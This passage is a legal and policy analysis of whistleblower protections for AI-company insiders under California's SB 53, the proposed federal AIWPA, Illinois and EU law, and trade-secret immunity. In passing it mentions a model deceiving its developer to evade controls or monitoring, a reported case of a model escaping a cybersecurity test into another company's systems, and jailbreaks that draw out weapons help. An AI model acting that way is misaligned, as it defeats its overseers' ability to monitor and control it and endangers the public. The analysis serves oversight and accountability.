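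The duty to report incidents mostly applies after the harm. Theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The one real exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company fails to report such deception, employees can report that failure before anyone is hurt. But they need to know that the company missed the deadline, and LawAI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report.

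### A substantial and specific danger

Under the AIWPA, the danger can be to public safety, public health or national security, and it can come from the development, deployment or use of AI. The bill sets no minimum death count or cost, and it does not limit the danger to a list of pathways. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this suits the uncertain risks of frontier AI better than SB 53's threshold. They add that federal law has protected disclosures of substantial and specific dangers for decades, and that courts have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe. Their comparison is a little unfair to SB 53 because it leaves out that employees can also report broken rules. They also name New York as the only state that goes beyond violations of law, but Illinois does too.

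The AIWPA's wording is narrower than most descriptions of it. The bill protects reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a danger, but not reports of the danger alone. An evaluator who discovers the cyberattack problem on Monday and writes to a senator on Tuesday may not be protected, because the company has had no time to respond. The same definition applies to reports inside the company, so read literally, the bill might not protect even the evaluator's first email to a manager. A court might read the bill more generously, and the evaluator needs only a reasonable belief that the company is failing to respond. Congress could avoid the problem by copying Illinois, which requires only that the employer's activity pose the danger.

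The bill covers two other subjects. One is a violation of federal law in connection with AI, so a breach of SB 53, a state law, would not count by itself. The other is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An engineer who finds model weights on a badly protected server could report the lapse without estimating how many people a thief might harm. This test is much easier to meet than SB 53's, and it covers a serious national security concern.

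Courts have also narrowed the phrase "substantial and specific". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears civil-service cases considered the case of the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after warning publicly that she had too few officers. The court told judges to weigh how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. It added that the law should not protect reports of dangers that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. The danger from too few patrols on a busy road fits these factors better than the danger that a terrorist might obtain a model, jailbreak it and successfully follow its advice. If courts read the AIWPA in the same way, companies will argue that many AI risks are too speculative.

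### The European test

In the European Union, a report must also concern a breach of a rule, but the rules cover more dangers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of infringements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Directive treats conduct as a breach if it is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. It also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur.

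The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. An insider who knows that a company has ignored such a risk can therefore report a violation. In California, ignoring the same risk might not be a violation, in which case the insider could report only the danger itself.

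### Three findings under each test

Two examples in the Institute for Law & AI's guide show how much the choice of legal test matters. In one, internal testing finds that a model, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. In the other, the model gives equally effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. This report assumes that both companies release their models without adequate safeguards. It adds a third example, in which a company releases a model that failed its biological-weapon tests and tells the public that it passed.

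The table shows how the wording of each test applies to these findings. It does not cover who may use each law, and its entries are judgements about the text rather than court rulings.

| Test | Help with a biological weapon | Help with conventional explosives | False claim about biological-weapon tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 without SB 53 | Only if the release breaks some law | Only if the release breaks some law | Only if the claim breaks some law, such as the ban on securities fraud |
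| SB 53: danger | Probably | No | Probably, because of the danger behind the claim |
| SB 53: rules for developers | Only if the company breaks its framework or withholds the results | Probably not | Yes |
| Illinois's general law | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the danger behind the claim |
| Federal law for civil servants | Probably | Probably | Probably, because of the danger behind the claim |
| AIWPA | Probably | Probably | Probably, because the company has not dealt with the danger |
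| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably | Possibly | Probably, if the company has not mitigated the risk |

The explosives finding fails SB 53's danger test only because of how the harm would occur. A single conventional bomb can kill enough people to meet the test, as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing did when it killed 168. But conventional explosives are not on the law's list of weapons, and a model that advises a human bomber is neither acting without supervision nor evading control. The institute thought that such an employee would probably lack protection under the draft even if the company had lied about the results. The enacted law may not help much, since a lie about explosives is not a lie about catastrophic risk. The case would be harder if a large developer had promised in its framework to test whether its models help with explosives and then had not done so. SB 53 defines a framework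 as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and it is unclear whether promises about other risks are binding.

The biological finding is easier, but the company could still argue that the model only repeats what textbooks and published papers already contain. The evaluator's best reply would be evidence that the model corrects mistakes and fills gaps as an expert would, because the information would then not be available elsewhere in a similar form.

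### What the insider has to believe

The standard of belief matters most when the insider turns out to be wrong. Under a "reasonable cause to believe" standard, the employee must have grounds that could lead a sensible person with the same information to the same conclusion. A "good faith" standard is usually easier to meet because it depends mainly on whether the employee is honest. Neither requires proof, and LawAI considers the reasonable-cause standard friendly to whistleblowers.

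An engineer might overhear colleagues saying that the new model "failed bio" and honestly conclude that the company is about to release something dangerous. The engineer would have a good chance of protection under Illinois's law, but under section 1102.5 or SB 53, a court might decide that an overheard remark was not enough. The evaluator who ran the tests would have a much stronger claim under any of these laws.

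SB 53 uses both standards. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act's rules. But the ban on retaliation protects only employees with reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI points out that an employee who has a good-faith belief but lacks reasonable cause could use the internal channel as intended, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation, and have no claim under SB 53. The AIWPA would require a reasonable belief throughout. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as requiring only good faith, which makes its protection sound broader than it is.

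Both standards work better for facts, such as a forged invoice, than for forecasts. An evaluator who estimates a 2% chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 200 people may never find out whether the estimate was sound. A colleague with the same test results might put the chance at 0.02%, and the company would probably call that colleague as a witness.

SB 53 requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, but it sets a threshold only for the size of the disaster, not for its probability. A 2% chance of 200 deaths could therefore qualify, although the expected number of deaths is four, while a near-certainty of 40 deaths could not. Lawmakers may have good reasons to care especially about the largest disasters, but employees are unlikely to find this rule intuitive.

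A test with many parts also gives an employee more ways to be wrong. The evaluator from the last section faces an expected loss of $267,360 if the law definitely covers the report. Suppose that under SB 53 the evaluator thinks a court is 80% likely to accept each of four beliefs as reasonable: that the harm is large enough, that it would come from a single incident, that it follows a listed pathway, and that the risk is material. If these chances are independent, the probability of passing all four is 41%, and the expected loss rises to about $425,000. With only two parts, "substantial" and "specific", the probability would be 64% and the expected loss about $364,000. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect, but they illustrate why LawAI worries that a high and hard-to-calculate threshold will discourage reports.

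### The case for a narrow test

The main argument for a narrow test is that it should produce better reports. Agencies have few people who can evaluate claims about frontier models, and an office that receives hundreds of complaints about minor faults may miss the one about a biological weapon. Employees can also tell from a high threshold which dangers the government most wants to hear about. LawAI sees a similar advantage in SB 53, which protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from staff who handle such risks, because those staff are likely to be well informed.

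A narrow test may also reduce leaks, because the law lets employees take confidential information out of the company on every subject it covers. The Institute for Law & AI warns that protecting public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce those capabilities.

But leaks depend more on who receives the information than on its subject. The institute proposes a substantial-and-specific-danger test and suggests that lawmakers worried about trade secrets could protect only reports to a secure government office or hotline. SB 53 limits protection to reports to officials or within the company, and exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials can still leak or lose what they receive, so a narrow test adds some security, but it does so by keeping the government from learning about the excluded dangers. It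 may also lead an insider who knows of an excluded danger to talk to a journalist, which is worse for secrecy than telling officials.

The argument about better reports has a similar weakness. SB 53's threshold sorts reports by the size of the possible harm, which is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. It excludes a thoroughly documented finding about explosives and may admit one about loss of control with much weaker evidence. A belief standard filters better for quality because it depends on the employee's grounds for concern. Illinois's good-faith standard filters less on evidence than California's standard does. A law that combined a broad danger test with a reasonable-belief standard would address much of the concern about quality. The civil-service law already combines them, and the AIWPA would come close.

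A broader test still involves a trade-off, because it will probably bring in more reports of lesser dangers, and someone has to read them. California's experience may eventually help show how large that problem is. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports received from covered employees under SB 53. These annual reports will contain little information about dangers that employees did not report because the test excluded them.

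SB 53 also has the practical advantage of having passed. The institute thought the bill's drafters clearly aimed to minimise controversy rather than give the strongest protection, and the broader federal bill has had much more difficulty passing.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AIWPA on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) still listed that as the latest action a year later. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the AIWPA by unanimous consent, a shortcut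 that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a larger House package, the Great American AI Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft had its own whistleblower protections.

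The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party and was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House had only one week of work left in mid-September before a break until after the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

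The FRONTIER Act could change what Californian insiders may report even if the AIWPA never passes. Trahan's office told Saxena that the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode SB 53's danger test without replacing it, employees in California would again have to point to a violation of law. But they could cite the new federal rules, since section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law.

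U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be broader than SB 53 in some respects. It keeps the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident rule, but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons with which a model might help, so a large enough attack could qualify even if a human directed it. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. In summer 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 treats an escape like that as a loss-of-control incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report it either way, so an employee who revealed that the company had failed to do so would be reporting a violation of federal law.

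## Who is protected, and who knows enough to report

If n people know about a danger and each reports it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If n people know about a danger and each independently has probability p of reporting it, the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^n. When each person has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 18% if 10 people know and 87% if 100 do. A government that relies on insiders should therefore care how many people know about a danger and how many of them the law protects.

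Hundreds of people help build a leading model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that developers named in their technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If all of them knew of a danger and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 25% for GPT-4, 41% for Llama 3 and 71% for Gemini. But most contributors never learn the result of any particular safety test. In the cyberattack example, perhaps ten evaluators and a few engineers and managers would know the result.

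### Why colleagues tend to stay silent together

The formula assumes that each person decides independently. Colleagues share managers, friendships and equity in the same company, so they are likely to speak or stay silent together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a team is so loyal that no member would ever report, and that otherwise each member has a 4% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance is still 2%. With 10 people, the chance of a report falls only from 18% to 17%. With 100 people, it falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more people could never raise it above 50%. The formula is therefore most misleading for large groups, where it gives the highest chance of a report.

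People also wait for somebody else to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students sitting in separate rooms heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% for students who thought there was one other listener and 31% for those who thought there were four. If five real listeners had each independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would have been 84%, about the same as with a single listener.

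These percentages don't carry over to AI companies, because a seizure lasts minutes and fetching help doesn't put anyone's job at risk. But ten evaluators who see an alarming result could still all fail to report it if each assumes that a senior colleague has already raised it.

Game theory suggests that a report can become less likely as more people know about a problem. In Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), one volunteer is enough to give everyone a benefit b, but each volunteer bears a cost c. If everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing it, the chance that no one volunteers is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), where n is the size of the group. When the cost is half the benefit, the chance of at least one volunteer is 75% in a group of two, 54% in a group of ten and about 50% in a group of a hundred. The basic model assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits,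 but real insiders differ, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually strong conscience or very little to lose. Having more people who know therefore probably does help, although the basic model predicts the opposite.

### Which groups the laws include

The table shows who could claim protection from retaliation under five laws and bills. The SB 53 column covers only reports of danger, because section 1102.5 already lets every employee report a violation of SB 53. Several entries are judgements about how a court would read the text.

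| Group | Section 1102.5 | SB 53: danger | AIWPA | New York's general law | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who manage catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other employees | Yes | Depends on their duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former employees | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual contractors | Only if legally employees | Only if legally employees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
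| Staff of outside evaluators | Probably not | No | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Board members | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Relatives | If they are employees | Not mentioned | Probably not | Probably not | Against retaliation at work |

SB 53 protects reports of danger only from an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says this phrase could be read broadly to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also be read narrowly to include only the safety team, or perhaps only the team members who deal with catastrophic risk.

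SB 53's text gives some support to the broad reading. Its whistleblower chapter covers a theft of weights that results only in lost property, although companies need not report such a theft to the state. AGORA's copy of the Act also shows that it requires courts to construe it liberally. In the cyberattack example, an engineer who built the weak safeguards would probably qualify, but a salesperson who happened to see the test results would not. LawAI expects the phrase to include most employees whose work relates to safety in some way, but courts may have to settle the question.

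The employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. That list was probably incomplete, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Employees may be unsure whether their company is above the computing threshold.

**Contractors.** The spring 2025 draft of SB 53 covered contractors, but the enacted law does not. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still described protections for "employees and contractors". The committee's September analysis listed the removal of contractors among changes lawmakers had made to answer opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* dates the narrowing to 2–5 September and reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's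 author, could not recall the details afterwards.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper that companies worried about their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. But contractors who know a secret can leak it whether or not the law protects them, and SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, all of which protect contractors. (Its comparison table is wrong to say that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs.)

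Some contractors may have protection anyway. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including certain contractors, and LawAI thinks the argument would suit those who work full-time for one company on long contracts. California's Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower chapter, generally treats a worker as an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. The code has many exceptions to this test, but where it applies, an AI developer would find it hard to show that testing models is outside its usual business. A contractor would still have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether they are protected.

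**Outside evaluators.** Developers hire specialist organisations and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) to test models before release. The July draft would have barred developers from using contracts to stop these organisations and their staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to officials. According to the committee's summary, the provision did not forbid retaliation, so a developer could still have refused to hire the evaluator again. Lawmakers then dropped the provision. According to Ganz and Koch, a non-disclosure agreement can now stop an evaluator from going to a regulator or even to the developer's own board.

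Some argue that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't share a developer's conflicts of interest. But evaluators depend on developers for access and future contracts, which is a conflict too. This dependence is a reason to protect them, since an unprotected evaluator that reports one client may lose its other clients as well.

A company can still retaliate against former employees by suing them, withholding their equity or damaging their reputation. The AIWPA would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). SB 53 does not mention former employees. Section 1102.5 forbids a new employer from punishing someone for a report about a previous one, which helps only those who have found another job.

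SB 53 requires large developers to show each director the reports from the internal channel every quarter, except any that accuse that director. Directors may therefore learn about more dangers than most employees, but SB 53 does not protect them if they go to the authorities. The EU Directive protects directors, as well as volunteers, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower.

The Directive also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving them out, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. That is a fair criticism of SB 53 itself, but section 1102.5 already forbids an employer to punish an employee for being a whistleblower's family member. This could help couples who work for the same company if one of them reports a violation of law.

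### What wider protection adds

Suppose 40 people know that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon: 8 specialists in catastrophic risk, 12 engineers with some safety or security duties, 10 other employees and 10 contractors. Each has a 2% chance of reporting if legally protected and a 0.2% chance if not. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently.

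| Who has protection | People protected | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 8% |
| Specialists (narrow reading of SB 53) | 8 | 20% |
| Specialists and engineers (broad reading) | 20 | 36% |
| All employees | 30 | 47% |
| All employees and contractors | 40 | 55% |

The choice between the two readings matters more here than adding contractors, but the numbers would be different for a company that leaves most of its testing to contractors. An outside evaluator who ran the test is also more useful to the government than an employee who only heard about it.

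Wider protection also brings more mistaken reports. Their expected number rises in proportion to the number of people who might report, while the chance of hearing about a real danger levels off. If each informed person has a 2% chance of reporting a real danger, going from 100 informed people to 200 raises the chance of at least one report from 87% to 98%, but it doubles the expected number of mistaken reports. This is a reasonable argument against encouraging everyone to report rumours, but a weak one against protecting contractors and evaluators with first-hand knowledge.

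### When reporting risks is the job

Suppose an evaluator writes to a manager that a new model has failed its biological-weapon tests, and the company fires the evaluator two weeks later. In court, the company may argue that the message was routine work, not whistleblowing, because evaluators send such messages every week. Lawyers call such statements duty speech, and Ganz and Koch warn in their best-practice guide that states do not protect it consistently. Safety researchers and red-teamers are especially exposed because companies hire them to find risks.

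Employers have won with this argument before. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), a federal appeals court denied whistleblower protection to a civil servant who had reported that farms were breaking conservation rules, because checking farms was his everyday job. Congress changed the law in 2012 to protect duty speech by civil servants, but those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also prove that the employer acted in reprisal. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting duty speech without this extra requirement.

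Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking whether or not they are part of the employee's duties, and New York's law has a similar rule. SB 53's ban on retaliation has no such wording, so a company could argue that the legislature deliberately excluded reports made as part of the job. The better argument is that SB 53 does cover them, because it protects reports of danger only from people whose job is to deal with such dangers. If reports made as part of the job didn't count, the Act would protect very few of the internal reports it plainly covers.

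Employers reasonably worry that any evaluator fired for poor work could claim to be a whistleblower, since nearly every evaluator has sent a manager bad news. But the employee must also show that the report contributed to the dismissal, which should defeat most weak claims.

The problem mainly affects internal reports, since writing to the Attorney General is rarely part of an evaluator's job. It still matters to the government because many whistleblowers report internally first. An evaluator who loses their job at that stage may never contact an official.

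### Letting fewer people know

A company that fears reports can also tell fewer people about its problems. SB 53 bans policies that prevent covered employees from disclosing what they know, but it does not require the company to tell them anything in particular. Under the formula, cutting the number of people who know from 100 to 10 reduces the chance of a report from 87% to 18%.

A small group is also easier to investigate. LawAI thinks companies could probably identify people who use SB 53's anonymous internal channel, especially if only covered employees can use it, and the Act does not expressly forbid companies to try. If fear of discovery cuts each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 1%, the chance that anyone reports falls to about 10%. But someone who knows that only two colleagues have seen a result has less reason to assume that one of them will report it.

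One possible remedy is randomised response, which *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes as a classic way to give people plausible deniability. Everyone answers the same question, but some answers are changed at random, so a single "yes" doesn't prove the person meant it. This works poorly when only three people know the secret, because officials need many answers to tell real warnings from random ones.

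AI developers restrict what their staff can see. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits access to sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues the company had admitted to the project. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scans to control access to certain rooms. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights.

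Companies also punish leaks. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking, and OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, though he disputes that account. None of this shows that a developer hid safety results to prevent whistleblowing.

Friebel and Guriev's *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012) suggests that a company might also respond to the threat of reports by paying employees to keep quiet. In their model, top managers who overstate the company's earnings pay for the silence of division managers who have evidence of it. These payments weaken the division managers' incentive to work hard, because a manager whose division does badly can still profit from knowing the truth.

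Suppose a division manager earns a bonus of $100,000 for good results and nothing for bad ones. If bad results also give the manager evidence worth $60,000 in hush money, success pays only $40,000 more than failure. If better legal protection raises the price of silence to $80,000, the difference shrinks to $20,000. The possibility of whistleblowing can therefore lead managers to work less hard, even when no one blows the whistle. But this happens only if top managers have something to hide, and a high enough price for silence could persuade them not to cheat.

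The model is about earnings, and applying it to AI is a guess. A developer could buy its staff's silence with equity or promotions, but keeping them ignorant would be cheaper. It could not easily hide a test result from the evaluators who ran the test, just as a chief executive cannot hide a division's results from its manager. But it could split the testing so that each evaluator sees only part of the result.

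Many of these restrictions have good security reasons behind them. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. The thief may be an employee. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing the company's AI trade secrets. SB 53 itself requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties".

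But these reasons apply much more to weights and algorithms than to the conclusions of safety tests. An evaluator does not need a copy of the weights to report that a model failed. Detailed results of biological tests can be dangerous, so a company may reasonably restrict them, but it could still tell its wider safety staff whether the model passed. A company that withholds even that has a weaker security justification, and those staff have less chance to spot its mistakes.

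Employees can't expose a false statement unless they know what the company said. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read the claims about their own work that their employer makes to inspectors. Employees would also meet the inspectors regularly, and all the meetings would be the same length so that whistleblowers didn't stand out. The proposal is meant for agreements between countries and would be expensive for a large company, but regulators could cheaply adapt the idea of showing employees the claims. California, for example, could let safety staff read the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

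Even this would not help much if very few people knew the truth. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could confine its secret to a small, vetted group under surveillance, and that automation may let fewer people develop AI. If AI systems run most of a developer's safety tests, a dangerous result that ten evaluators would once have seen might be seen by only two.

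## Trade secrets and the limits on public disclosure

An evaluator who is protected from dismissal can still be sued over the contents of their report. AI developers treat most of what they know about their models as confidential, and trade-secret law protects part of it. Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it.

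Model weights are the clearest candidate for trade secret protection because they are valuable to rivals. But the law blog Written Description (2025) says only that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets, and they are no longer secret once a developer publishes them. Training methods can also qualify, as long as rivals haven't worked them out independently. They are easier to take than weights, because a useful technique may be short enough for an engineer to remember.

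Safety test results are a harder case. A report on the cyberattack tests would contain the prompts that got past the safeguards, the design of the tests and the scores. The prompts and the design may well qualify as trade secrets, because a rival could use them in its own work. The company has a weaker claim to the bare conclusion that the model can mount serious attacks and that the managers knew it. That conclusion is worth keeping secret mainly because it is embarrassing, and while a rival could mention it in a sales pitch, it would learn little from it about building models. The evaluator still can't count on a court agreeing. A court has to see the information before it can judge whether it is a trade secret, and in the meantime the company can assert that it is.

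An employee who wrongly discloses a trade secret can be sued under state or federal law. A federal court can order the employee to stop and to pay damages. If the employee acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can also award the company its legal fees and additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

Criminal charges are less likely. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. An engineer who takes files to a competitor is much more likely to meet those conditions than an evaluator who sends a test report to an agency.

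### Why lawmakers limit what they protect

If a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a developer could obtain a rival's training methods by hiring an engineer who disclosed them and called the disclosure a warning about risk. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this would harm innovation in the long run, because developers have less reason to invest in research if competitors soon get the results.

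The worry is especially relevant in California, where researchers can change jobs easily. The state refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. Its courts have also long rejected "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine that lets a company block a former employee from taking a job in which they could hardly avoid using its secrets. Paetkau (2017), in *'Inevitable disclosure' of trade secrets*, notes that some decisions suggested the doctrine might be available under federal law. Because of California's limits, a developer there relies heavily on trade-secret law when a researcher leaves.

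But the main laws and bills (Section 1102.5, SB 53 and the AIWPA) protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, not disclosures to competitors. The hiring argument works better against protecting public disclosure, because competitors can also read what is made public.

Lawmakers also can't be sure that stronger trade secrecy leads to more innovation. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017) compared American inventors affected by changes in the inevitable-disclosure doctrine with inventors who were not. They found that strengthening trade secrecy in employers' favour reduced innovation, as measured by patents. Part of the drop seems to have come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, so the result may overstate how many inventions were lost. The study also concerns job changes, not whistleblowing.

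The other argument for limits is that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce or exploit it. How much it helps them depends on what the whistleblower publishes. If a whistleblower reveals that a released model can carry out cyberattacks, criminals learn which model to try, and they could use any published prompts to get past its safeguards. If the company has not released the model, the statement alone is of very little use to criminals, though a foreign government may learn from it that the capability is achievable.

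Publication can also reduce the danger, because a company under public pressure may repair the model before criminals find the weakness themselves. Security researchers face the same conflict when they find a software flaw, and many tell the maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. A whistleblower law could similarly protect publication only after officials have had time to act.

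### When secrecy hides the danger

Trade-secret law developed to stop competitors from copying information such as the formula for Coca-Cola. Varadarajan (2014) argued that companies increasingly used it to keep information from consumers and watchdog groups, and that the law made no allowance for a departing employee who discloses a risk to public health. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, examine secrecy claims in lawsuits and public-records disputes where the public has a pressing interest in the information.

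Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road, and the secrecy of its software helped it deceive regulators for years. In New Jersey, a court ordered the maker of a police breathalyser to disclose its source code. The software's detection of catastrophic errors turned out to be switched off, so the device could appear to work while running invalid instructions. The code also consisted largely of general algorithms that arguably weren't trade secrets.

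The breathalyser case supports this argument better than the Volkswagen case, because the secrecy claim was doubtful and the fault could affect criminal convictions. An engineer who revealed Volkswagen's conduct would have been reporting a violation of law, which is the kind of report that American law protects best.

AI developers also use trade secrecy to resist disclosure. *Trade Secrets vs AI* (Jhamb, 2026) reports that xAI has gone to court against a requirement to disclose information about training data. SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published safety documents where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what is necessary and must describe its reasons, but readers cannot see what it removed. An employee who has read the full document can tell whether a missing passage describes a training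 method or a failed test.

The law can still treat important AI information as secret. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, warn that exceptions for areas of significant public interest are likely to be uncertain and too broad, and to work badly. An exception for whistleblowers is easier to control because it can specify who receives the information and for what purpose.

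### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Before 2016, American courts sometimes excused an employee who disclosed a trade secret in the public interest. Their decision depended on what the information was, how the employee had obtained it and why they disclosed it. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, objected on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) that this approach let a company sue an employee who had told only the government, even though the secret remained safe. He added that most potential whistleblowers didn't know the exception existed.

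*Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposed letting employees give evidence of lawbreaking to officials and attorneys as trusted intermediaries. The law requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and professional rules require the same of attorneys, so employees could report to them without handing the evidence to a competitor. Congress adopted the idea from an earlier draft of the article in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which took effect on 11 May 2016. The immunity for these disclosures is in section 1833(b) of Title 18.

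| Wording | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "An individual" | Any person, including a contractor or an outside evaluator's employee | Probably an evaluation organisation itself |
| "criminally or civilly liable under any Federal or State trade secret law" | Prosecutions and lawsuits over trade secrets | Claims under other laws, such as those on contracts, property and computer access |
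| "in confidence" | A private report | An interview, a social media post or testimony at an open hearing |
| "to a Federal, State, or local government official" | Regulators and prosecutors, and probably members of Congress | Journalists, academics and foreign regulators |
| "or to an attorney" | A lawyer who advises the employee | A friend or a support group with no lawyer involved |
| "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" | A disclosure made only to report or look into the matter | A disclosure that also serves another purpose |
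| "a suspected violation of law" | A suspected breach of any law, even if the suspicion is mistaken | A danger that breaks no law |

The immunity covers more people than SB 53 does. SB 53 does not protect an outside evaluator from retaliation for showing a test report to the California Attorney General, but the evaluator is immune from a trade-secret suit if they suspect a violation. But the immunity does not appear to cover a San Francisco engineer who sends the same report to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the office is not part of any American government.

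The reference to attorneys may be the most useful part for someone still deciding whether to report. It lets an evaluator show a lawyer the actual test results and ask whether they reveal a violation, instead of describing them vaguely to protect a trade secret.

"Solely" is the hardest word to apply, because a company might argue that a whistleblower with a grudge also wanted revenge. The better reading is that the word refers to the purpose of the disclosure, not the employee's feelings about the company. On that reading, an evaluator who dislikes a manager but gives the results to an agency only so that it can investigate would have immunity. The evaluator might not have immunity if they also used the documents to negotiate a larger severance payment.

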